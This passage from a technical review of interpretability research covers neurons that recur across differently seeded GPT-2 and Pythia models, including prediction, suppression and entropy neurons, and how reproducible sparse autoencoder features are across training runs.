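To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit or, using the language-processing package spaCy, whether it is a plural noun. The test's score for a neuron is the fraction of the variance in its activation v that the label y accounts for:

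$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here β is the fraction of tokens labelled yes, and σ² is the variance. If a label applies to 10 percent of tokens, a neuron with an activation of 5 on exactly those tokens and 0 on all others scores 1. If the neuron fires on only half of the labelled tokens, it scores 0.47, because the label no longer determines whether the neuron fires.

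With these tests they sorted many of the neurons into families. Layer numbers in the table start at 0.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subclass of unigram neurons |
| Previous-token | Whatever follows a certain kind of token, such as one with a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
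| Position | Certain positions in the text, whatever the token | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as medical text or places in Japan | No particular layers reported |

Unigram neurons are the most common. They are a little puzzling because a transformer already begins by turning each token into its own vector. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that those vectors don't hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that the neurons extend them. This would help because the tokeniser may represent a common word such as "on" with four different tokens, with or without a capital and with or without a preceding space, and the same letters can form part of a longer word. Some neurons for "an" respond differently to the separate word and to the "an" inside "Gigantism".

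Alphabet neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 exist for 18 of the 26 English letters. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron that seemed to depend only on whether the preceding token contained a comma, so they reran the unigram tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more previous-token neurons. Position neurons are unexpected for the same reason as unigram neurons, since GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream before the first layer.

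Semantic neurons are the hardest to identify automatically, because there is no simple rule for deciding whether a token belongs to a medical text. Gurnee and colleagues used two substitutes for such a rule, the label for which part of the Pile a text comes from and topics they named by hand after a statistical model had grouped the words. They found neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and many that respond to non-English text. They expect this method missed many interpretable neurons. Their list of families is partial and has no overall counts, so we can't work out from it what fraction of the universal neurons is semantic.

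Several of the families respond to properties that a model can read almost directly from the input, such as the current token, the previous token or the position. Any two models with the same tokeniser and training text receive these properties in the same form. The syntax and semantic neurons are stronger evidence of convergence, because a model has to work out from context, for example, whether a passage is medical.

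### Near-duplicates within one model

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in their own model. Several neurons may respond to the same word, and Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. If all 105 are in GPT2-medium's model a, they make up 8 percent of its 1,253 universal neurons. The criterion for universality lets several neurons in one model share a counterpart in another, so the number of distinct roles is below 1,253.

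Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find duplicate neurons, because one neuron with doubled output weights could have the same effect as two. They consider several explanations. Weight decay might encourage spreading a function over several neurons. Splitting one neuron into two copies with half the output weights each halves the penalty on the output weights, though it doubles the penalty on the input weights. Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, might also encourage spare copies, although these models apply it to the output of the feed-forward layer and not to individual neurons. Some duplicates could remain from earlier in training, when they were useful.

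Alternatively, the neurons may only look like duplicates. They could all respond to a common feature while each also responds to its own rare ones, or they could each estimate the same feature with independent errors, so that their combined estimate is more accurate than any single one. Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal copies, which favours these two explanations. If apparent duplicates do respond to different rare features, some universal neurons are less monosemantic than their most frequent activations suggest.

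### How the share changes during training

All these results come from a single point in training. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT2-small through saved copies at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which are 25, 50 and 75 percent of the full run. They used 5 million tokens from the Pile and the same kind of randomly mixed baseline. They also varied the cut-off, with the following shares of universal neurons:

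| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the neurons that recur late in the run have counterparts a quarter of the way through. At a cut-off of 0.5, the share of neurons with counterparts at 100,000 steps is 83 percent of the share at 300,000. It rises by 0.82 percentage points between 100,000 and 200,000 steps and by only 0.15 over the next 100,000. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but without measurements from the first quarter of training we can't tell whether they appear gradually or all at once.

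The cut-off affects the share of neurons counted as universal more than the stage of training does. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share, and raising it to 0.6 cuts the share by more than half. These ratios are nearly the same at all three stages, so the share grows during training at any of these cut-offs. The figure of about 5 percent for GPT2-small applies only at 0.5. The counts fall smoothly as the cut-off rises, with no sign of a natural threshold separating universal neurons from the rest.

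Nandan and colleagues also asked whether the same neurons remain universal during training. They define persistence as the probability that a neuron that was universal at an earlier stage is still universal at a later one, and report values above 80 percent. Persistence is lowest in layers 2 to 5 and consistently above 90 percent in the last two layers. It is slightly lower from 100,000 to 300,000 steps than from 100,000 to 200,000 or from 200,000 to 300,000.

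These figures allow for some turnover. If between 80 and 100 percent of the universal neurons at 100,000 steps were still universal at 200,000, then between 15 and 32 percent of the later group were new. Some of this turnover may be only apparent, because a neuron that moves from 0.51 to 0.49 stops counting as universal even though it has barely changed. Persistence can also overstate stability, because a neuron whose preferred inputs changed would still count as persistent if its counterpart changed in the same way, or if it matched a new counterpart, and its score stayed high.

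### Pairwise matches and averages

Nandan and colleagues report a higher percentage for GPT2-small than Gurnee and colleagues (5.71 versus 4.16 percent), but the two papers count universal neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues average a neuron's excess correlation over the four partner models before applying the cut-off. Nandan and colleagues apply the cut-off to each partner model separately, then average the four resulting percentages.

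Consider two invented neurons:

| Excess correlation with | b | c | d | e | Average | Universal by the average | Universal pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.475 | No | In one set of four |
| Neuron 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.525 | Yes | In three sets of four |

Averaging is suited to finding neurons that recur across retrained models in general, while the pairwise rule is suited to measuring how much two particular models have in common. A neuron that the pairwise rule selects may have a close match in only one other model, so calling it universal uses the word more loosely.

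The pairwise rule should give a somewhat higher percentage even for identical data. At 300,000 steps, 5.6 percent of neurons score between 0.4 and 0.5, and 3.3 percent score between 0.5 and 0.6. So when a neuron's score varies from partner to partner, more neurons can rise above 0.5 in a single comparison than fall below it.

The size of this effect is roughly half the variance of a neuron's scores across partners, multiplied by how steeply the density of scores falls near the cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues found a spread of 0.105 for universal neurons in GPT2-medium, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05. The density falls from 56 to 33 percent of neurons per unit of score over a distance of 0.1, a slope of about 230. The effect is therefore ½ × 0.05² × 230, or about 0.3 percentage points.

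The counting rule therefore explains only a small part of the 1.55-point gap, unless the scores vary much more between partners in GPT2-small than in GPT2-medium. The text sample may explain more, because Nandan and colleagues used one-twentieth as many tokens. A word that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about five times in their sample, so the correlation between two neurons that fire on it depends on those few cases. The stage of training probably doesn't help explain the gap, since the share of universal neurons was still rising slightly at 300,000 steps and should be higher in a finished model.

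### Does the share fall with model size?

GPT2-small's share of universal neurons is more than three times GPT2-medium's. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share, and cite an observation by Bills and colleagues that fewer neurons in larger models have good explanations in plain language.

Size can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons and layers as GPT2-small, and a residual stream of the same width, but its share is 1.26 percent, about a third of GPT2-small's. That is almost identical to the share in GPT2-medium, which has 2.7 times as many neurons.

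GPT2-small and Pythia-160M differ in several respects. GPT2-small was trained on OpenWebText with dropout, and Pythia-160M on the Pile without it. GPT2-small adds a vector for each absolute position to its input, while Pythia-160M encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention layers, which might make position neurons less useful. Pythia-160M also has a longer context and lower numerical precision. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Training on the collection that supplied the test tokens evidently doesn't guarantee a high share, because Pythia-160M was trained on it.

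The two GPT-2 sizes make a cleaner comparison because they share their training data, dropout rate, position encoding and precision. The larger model has a smaller share of universal neurons, but much of the drop comes from its larger total number of neurons. If GPT2-medium had the same 1,530 or so universal neurons as GPT2-small, its share would be 1.56 percent, not far above the actual 1.27 percent. GPT2-small's neurons also have more similar weights, so more of its universal neurons may be near-duplicates of one another, and the number of distinct roles could differ less between the two models than the counts do. Gurnee and colleagues compare only two GPT-2 sizes, with one reference model for each, and leave the effect of scale as an open question.

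The models' predictions may follow a different trend from their share of universal neurons. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how far apart the next-token probabilities of differently seeded models are. The predictions first converge sharply during training, then diverge, and then slowly converge again. This last phase is faster in larger models and doesn't occur in the smaller ones. Predictions can converge while the share of universal neurons falls, because two models can predict the same tokens while distributing the computation differently across their neurons.

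The largest model for which a literature search found a count of neurons that recur across seeds is GPT2-medium, which has 410 million parameters according to Gurnee and colleagues. The search found only one later count, by Nandan and colleagues, for the smaller GPT-2. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) also compares models across seeds, but it examines attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Heads are easier to compare because each produces a table of scores between tokens, and this table has the same layout in every model.

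Larger tests are difficult because someone has to train a large model several times, and because the number of neuron pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest reducing the number of comparisons by looking only at neurons at similar depths, where the best matches tend to be. For two 24-layer models, restricting the search to the same layer and its immediate neighbours would leave 70 of the 576 pairs of layers, or about 12 percent of the correlations.

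## Neurons that have the same effect on the output across seeds

Finding neurons that fire on the same tokens takes billions of pairwise correlations. Comparing neurons' effects on the output takes less computation, because researchers can estimate each effect from the weights of a single model. They then look for a recurring role, which is a looser criterion than a recurring neuron. Suppose two models each have a neuron that makes years more likely as the next token, but one fires after the names of months and the other after the word "since". Their activations would hardly correlate, so neither would count as universal, but they have the same role. A role can also recur when one model uses three neurons for it and another uses ten.

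### Projecting output weights onto the vocabulary

The last step of a transformer normalises the residual stream vector x and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

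Raising one token's logit makes that token more likely and all others less likely. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

The product of W_U and a neuron's output weights w_out estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit when it fires. The estimate covers only the direct effect, not what later layers do with the neuron's output, and it omits the final normalisation.

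This product is better than decoder cosines for comparing separately trained models because it doesn't depend on how the residual stream is rotated. A rotation Q changes the output weights to Qw_out and the unembedding matrix to W_U Qᵀ, which leaves their product the same. The vocabulary therefore provides a shared coordinate system for any two models with the same tokeniser. One could use these coordinates to pair neurons by their effects, but Gurnee and colleagues compare how common each kind of effect is at each depth.

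They distinguish three kinds by the shape of the distribution of effects over the vocabulary. The table shows invented examples for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, with an ordinary neuron for comparison:

| Kind | Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 500 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 for 500 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
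| Partition | +1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary | Normally distributed around 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

High kurtosis means that a neuron affects a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all, and the sign of the skew shows whether it promotes or suppresses them. Partition neurons affect most of the vocabulary, so they have high variance. Gurnee and colleagues calculate these statistics from the cosine between w_out and each row of W_U, which removes differences in the lengths of the vectors.

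In GPT2-medium, one prediction neuron promotes the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and one suppression neuron suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that do not. Some neurons have very narrow roles. The forum post *We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes one whose activation tracks the prediction of a single token, " an". Over about 10 million tokens, the model predicted " an" more often when the neuron fired more strongly.

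### Prediction neurons first, suppression neurons last

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every neuron in all five GPT2-medium models, including those without a counterpart. In each model, prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the midpoint, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern, because if output weights pointed in random directions, their effects should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis near 3.

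GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to compute logits at the end, which could make some neurons look like suppression neurons when they are not. A neuron that erased information about the current token would also appear to suppress that token as a prediction. *Neurons in Large Language Models* describes some neurons that fire on a particular token and then remove information about it from the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern. This extends the finding to a second family and to larger models, but it does not provide another comparison between seeds because the five models differ in size.

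*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar order across 11 models from the GPT, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons are most common about 85 percent of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons outnumber them towards the end. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also finds both kinds mainly in the last layers of OLMo-7B. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines models that run one block of layers several times. It finds that most of them have these neurons mainly in the final layers, which run only once, but one model, Ouro, has them in the repeated block.

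Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. They suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain. By promoting tokens and then suppressing them, a model could combine several neurons into a better calibrated estimate than any one of them gives alone. Gurnee and colleagues propose the same explanation for near-duplicate neurons. The correlation is consistent with this idea, but testing it would require removing some of the neurons and measuring how well the model's probabilities match the outcomes.

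The depth pattern is a weak form of recurrence. Kurtosis and skew describe the shape of a neuron's effects, not which tokens it affects, so two models could have identical curves but suppress entirely different tokens. The evidence is stronger for late neurons that also fire on the same inputs. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. But most neurons with these roles may have no close counterpart. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports that nearly 15 percent of neurons per layer in the Phi models are prediction neurons and 25 percent are suppression neurons, whereas only about 1 to 5 percent of neurons in the GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M are universal.

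### Entropy neurons

Projection onto the vocabulary misses one role almost completely. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons with large weights, since weight decay should shrink weights that aren't useful. Most of the neurons they found fire on the start-of-text token. But neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium's model a, which has the 15th largest weights, does not seem to affect the output much. Its direct effect on the logits, measured by variance, is the smallest of any neuron in the model. No later layer can use its output, so its large weights seem to serve no purpose.

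The explanation lies in the final layer normalisation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}}$$

Here the mean and variance are taken over the vector's entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that W_U maps to zero, the variance rises. The division then shrinks the rest of the vector, including the part that determines the logits, so all logits move closer together.

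Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent. If the neuron doubles the denominator, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 percent. The order stays the same, but the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. To double the denominator, the neuron must add a perpendicular vector about 1.7 times as long as the existing one, so it needs large output weights.

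Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at different values and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the denominator and the entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. They also found a neuron in the previous layer whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886), and raising its activation lowers the entropy. GPT2-small has an even more striking pair of opposing neurons.

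They cautioned that forcing a neuron to a chosen value shows what it can do, but not that the model uses it to regulate confidence on ordinary text. They also found that a higher activation sometimes lowered the entropy. One possible reason is that the residual stream already has a component in the opposite direction, so the neuron's output first cancels that component and makes the whole vector shorter.

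### Entropy neurons in other model families

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the explanation directly. They first asked how W_U can ignore a direction at all, since it maps 768 dimensions to more than 50,000 in GPT-2 small. A singular value decomposition splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly W_U responds to each. The response drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so have practically no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these an effective null space. For each neuron, they measured how much of its output falls there:

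$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_{\text{out}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}$$

The columns of V₀ are the ignored directions. With 12 such directions out of 768, a randomly oriented neuron would have a ρ of about 0.13. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, so their ρ is close to 1.

They then set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, called the total effect. They repeated the measurement with the LayerNorm denominator frozen to get the direct effect. If the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect is 0.002, LayerNorm accounts for 80 percent of the total effect. Freezing the denominator made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

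Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in seven models: GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LayerNorm explains about 80 percent of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia and Gemma models, where most of the effect comes from some other mechanism.

Training with dropout may account for part of the variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. They found that with dropout, the directions with the least effect on the logits through W_U had even less. They expect this to encourage entropy neurons, but they compared only the unembedding matrices, not the number of entropy neurons.

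In GPT-2 small, the entropy neuron that Stolfo and colleagues studied most closely slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It matters most for repeated text. When they gave the model the same 100 tokens twice and capped the neuron's activation on the second pass at its first-pass average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent. Disabling attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activation. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons help regulate copying from the context.

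*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the top three such neurons together from GPT-2 medium lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent.

Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which they found in GPT-2 small and in Pythia 410M and 1B. These neurons also affect confidence, by acting directly on the logits to move the predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Those frequencies are a reasonable guess when the model has little other information.

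Whether entropy neurons count as recurring depends partly on how researchers select them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) starts with the quarter of last-layer neurons that have the largest weights and selects the ten whose effect varies least across the logits. This rule yields ten neurons in any model, whether or not they regulate confidence, so the LayerNorm measurements are better evidence that the role exists. The study finds that a model has largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training (further training that, for example, turns a base model into an assistant). But the later model starts from the earlier one's weights, so this overlap is weak evidence about separately trained models.

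The evidence for entropy neurons covers more model families than seeds. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism in one seed of each GPT-2 size, and the seven models that Stolfo and colleagues study differ in more than their seeds. But models from different families also start from different random weights, so a role that appears in five families probably doesn't depend on one particular seed. Its strength and the number of neurons involved could still vary between seeds.

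### Neurons that switch off attention heads

Some neurons affect the output by controlling an attention head. At each position, a head distributes its attention over that position and the earlier ones, and the shares must add up to 1, so it cannot ignore every token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that heads use the marker at the start of the text as a default target, because attending to it adds very little to the residual stream. For the median head in GPT2-medium's model a, the vector contributed by this marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

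Suppose a head gives 20 percent of its attention to the marker and 80 percent to other tokens. If a neuron raises the marker's share to 90 percent, the other tokens' share drops to 10 percent, and their contribution falls to an eighth of its former size. The other tokens can keep the same proportions relative to one another, so the neuron mostly reduces the strength of the head's output.

To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a score from the weights:

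$$h = w_{\text{out}}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{BOS}}$$

The matrix W_Q turns the residual stream into the head's query, and k_BOS is the key of the beginning-of-sequence marker. Attention increases with the dot product of query and key, so a neuron with a positive score should increase the head's attention to the marker and reduce the head's output. A neuron with a negative score should do the opposite.

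Gurnee and colleagues tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5. They removed the neuron's contribution to that head's input but left its other effects in place. Where the neuron had been active, the head then attended less to the marker and produced a larger output. They show five more examples in later layers of the same GPT2-medium model. This establishes that the role exists in one model, but not how consistently it recurs across seeds.

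### Does removing universal neurons do more damage?

The evidence so far for what these neurons do comes from their weights and from tests on small numbers of neurons. Nandan and colleagues tested whether GPT2-small's predictions depend more on universal neurons overall than on the rest. They set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then did the same for non-universal neurons. They report that removing all universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little.

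They measured the change in two ways, by the increase in loss and by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is also above zero when the model's confidence changes but its preferred token stays the same. In the three-token example above, halving the logits gives a divergence of 0.12 although the order of the tokens doesn't change. But removing universal neurons also increased the loss, so it made the predictions worse on average.

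Removing the neurons that aren't universal has a surprisingly small effect. At 300,000 training steps, about 2,100 of GPT2-small's 36,864 neurons are universal at the usual cut-off of 0.5, an average of 175 in each layer of 3,072. Each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so removing the other nearly 35,000 neurons would delete about 53 million weights, a third of the 160 million parameters that Gurnee and colleagues list for the model. If the predictions barely changed, one could discard those weights without retraining the model.

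The claim is even stronger at a cut-off of 0.6, where Nandan and colleagues report the same overall trend although only 2.4 percent of neurons, or about 890, count as universal. The non-universal group they remove then includes more than half of the neurons that were universal at 0.5. Taken literally, the results mean that about 74 neurons per layer account for nearly all of the feed-forward layers' contribution to the output.

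The experiment may have removed fewer neurons than the results section states. In the methods section, Nandan and colleagues describe removing universal and "control (non-universal) neurons", but in the results they describe removing all non-universal ones. If the control group was a sample about as large as the universal group, a small effect would be much easier to believe, but they describe no such sample. A mistake in selecting or zeroing the neurons could also produce the result. Only a rerun that checks which neurons are switched off can distinguish these explanations.

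Setting neurons to zero makes the small effect harder to explain. Universal neurons are usually inactive, so zeroing them changes little on most tokens. Many non-universal neurons are active much more often, and zeroing them also removes their average contribution, which later layers adapted to during training. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this second problem by replacing a neuron's activation with its average.

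Even with a control group of equal size, removing universal neurons could do more damage for reasons unrelated to their recurrence. They tend to have larger weights, so removing one takes away more than removing a typical neuron. The effect also depends on the layer. When Nandan and colleagues removed universal neurons one layer at a time, the first layer had by far the largest effect. Many universal neurons there respond to particular words, and an error there can affect every later layer. Some universal neurons respond to the marker at the start of the text. Removing those could disturb the many attention heads that attend to that marker, even though the neurons fire at only one position.

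A fair comparison would set the universal neurons to their average activations, then do the same to many random groups of non-universal neurons with the same number in each layer and similar weights and firing rates. Until someone runs this comparison, the existing experiment supports only the claim that GPT2-small's predictions depend on its universal neurons as a group, not that the other 94 percent are dispensable or that neurons matter more because they recur.

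## SAE features when only the autoencoder is retrained

When researchers retrain only the SAE, any difference between the dictionaries comes from the SAE's training and not from the language model. Paulo and Belrose also gave every SAE the same text in the same order, so the training runs differed only in the SAE's random starting weights.

### Nine dictionaries for one layer

The main experiment uses the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Each TopK SAE has 32,768 features and was trained on 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Two of these SAEs share 42 percent of their features under the strict rule, which compares both encoder and decoder vectors.

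Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35 percent of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of a match in each new SAE, only about 1 percent (0.58⁸) would remain unmatched after eight. The chance of a match must therefore vary widely between features, with some matching in most SAEs and others in almost none.

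The share of features found in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are compared. A power law fits the decline significantly better if it levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would never have a counterpart in another SAE. But the curve covers only two to nine SAEs, so it is weak evidence about a comparison of a hundred.

Paulo and Belrose found the least overlap in the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs with 131,072 features each, trained on one of its feed-forward layers, shared only 30 percent of their features. All three percentages are the same in the January 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026.

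Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective's many local optima. An SAE's starting weights determine which one it reaches. They add that TopK may increase the disagreement because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can switch one feature off and another on. Even so, they had expected different optima to share more features.

### Whether unshared features are interpretable

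A feature that only one SAE finds might have no clear meaning. To check, Paulo and Belrose showed a language model 40 text examples that activate a feature and asked for a short explanation. The model then had to use the explanation to identify which of 200 sequences activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and half of the features scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

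Features found in more SAEs have higher-scoring explanations on average, but many features found only once also score well. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scores 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it. The partner's explanation, a vague one about characters inside longer words, scores 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose their examples to show this contrast, so the pair shows that a training run can miss an interpretable feature, but not how often this happens.

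### Reappearance in 95 retrained SAEs

With enough SAEs, one can estimate how likely each individual feature is to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active on any token, and saw 1 billion tokens, again in the same order for every seed. They took one SAE as the anchor and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its features:

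$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here e_i is the decoder vector of feature i in the anchor, e_j^(k) is the decoder vector of feature j in the kth other SAE, and the expression in braces counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 other SAEs has a rate of 0.8.

On average, a feature reappears in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. By the 95 and 5 percent cut-offs, 52.2 percent of the features are stable and 9.8 percent are unstable. The remaining 38 percent must therefore reappear, on average, in roughly 60 to 67 percent of the other SAEs.

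Unstable features account for less than 5 percent of the dictionary's activity. Since 64 features are active per token, we can also calculate the intermediate group's share as the remainder:

| Group | Features | Mean firing rate | Active per token | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8,552 | 0.44% | 37.6 | 59% |
| Intermediate | 6,226 | 0.38% | 23.5 | 37% |
| Unstable | 1,606 | 0.18% | 2.9 | 4.5% |

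More than a third of the other 95 percent of firings belong to features that reappear in some SAEs but not in others, so the 95 percent can't all be counted as reproducible.

### Removing stable and unstable features

Firing counts don't show how much a feature contributes when it fires, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed features and measured the damage. For each group size N, they switched off N randomly chosen stable features in one test and 4N randomly chosen unstable ones in another. They used four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower firing rate. This overcompensates, since four unstable features together fire an average of 0.72 times per hundred tokens, compared with 0.44 times for one stable feature.

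Even with this advantage, removing unstable features barely lowered the explained variance, while removing far fewer stable ones lowered it much more. Gerasimov and colleagues also replaced GPT-2's original activations with the reduced reconstructions, and the effect on next-token loss followed the same pattern. Part of the reason is that some stable features activate very strongly. The experiment compares only the most and least stable features, so it doesn't show how much those in between contribute.

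Unstable features also respond more often to substrings, and stable ones to phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain the features and kept the explanations that predicted activations well. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9 percent of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4.1 and 32.0 percent. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, after seeing 100 explanations labelled only 0 or 1, sorted another 100 with 88 percent accuracy.

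Stable features are also 4.5 times as likely to have an explanation with a perfect score. But a high score doesn't prove that a feature is real, since SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2 can also achieve high scores. Unstable features from different seeds lie largely in the same subspaces, so they aren't simply noise.

### Sparsity, training length and dictionary size

Allowing more features to be active at once makes TopK SAEs less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M, and Gerasimov and colleagues found it on GPT-2, where raising k from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share of features from 5.3 to 11.8 percent and reduced the stable share from 61.9 to 49.9 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a lower k leaves an SAE fewer ways to decompose the same activations.

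Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds grows with training. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share of features falls early, then levels off at about 8 percent. The share is 9.8 percent at 1 billion tokens, so training ten times longer removes less than a fifth of the remaining instability. The stable share keeps growing, but more and more slowly. In this setting, stopping training too soon doesn't fully explain why some features are unstable.

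The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose report that larger dictionaries overlap less, and conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two ways this could happen. They generated artificial data from a known list of features, trained TopK SAEs on it and measured the average cosine between matched decoder vectors:

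| True features | SAE features | Similarity to true features | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An SAE with twice as many features as it needs finds the true ones, but several of its features can represent the same true feature, in ways that differ between runs. An SAE with too few features has to omit or merge most of the true ones, and which ones it omits or merges also varies between runs. If so, enlarging an SAE should increase agreement between runs while it is too small and reduce agreement once it is too large. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so we can't predict whether enlarging a given SAE will increase or reduce agreement.

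Results from real models are mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features at three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The larger dictionary had a lower share of stable features in seven of the nine cases, but its share of unstable features was higher in five and lower in four. The unstable share fell from 21.9 to 8.8 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 6.2 to 46.8 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

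Feature stability also varies with depth. With 16,384 features, the unstable share drops from 21.9 percent at layer 4 to 3.1 percent at layer 10 in GPT-2, and from 4.2 percent at layer 7 to 0.5 percent at layer 18 in Gemma-2. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap in the middle layers and less in the early and last layers. Differences of a few percentage points between settings deserve little weight, because results for the same layer and feature count also vary between experiments. For layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 features, the comparison across models gives 8.0 percent unstable and 44.7 percent stable, while the main experiment gives 9.8 and 52.2 percent.

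### L1 and TopK autoencoders

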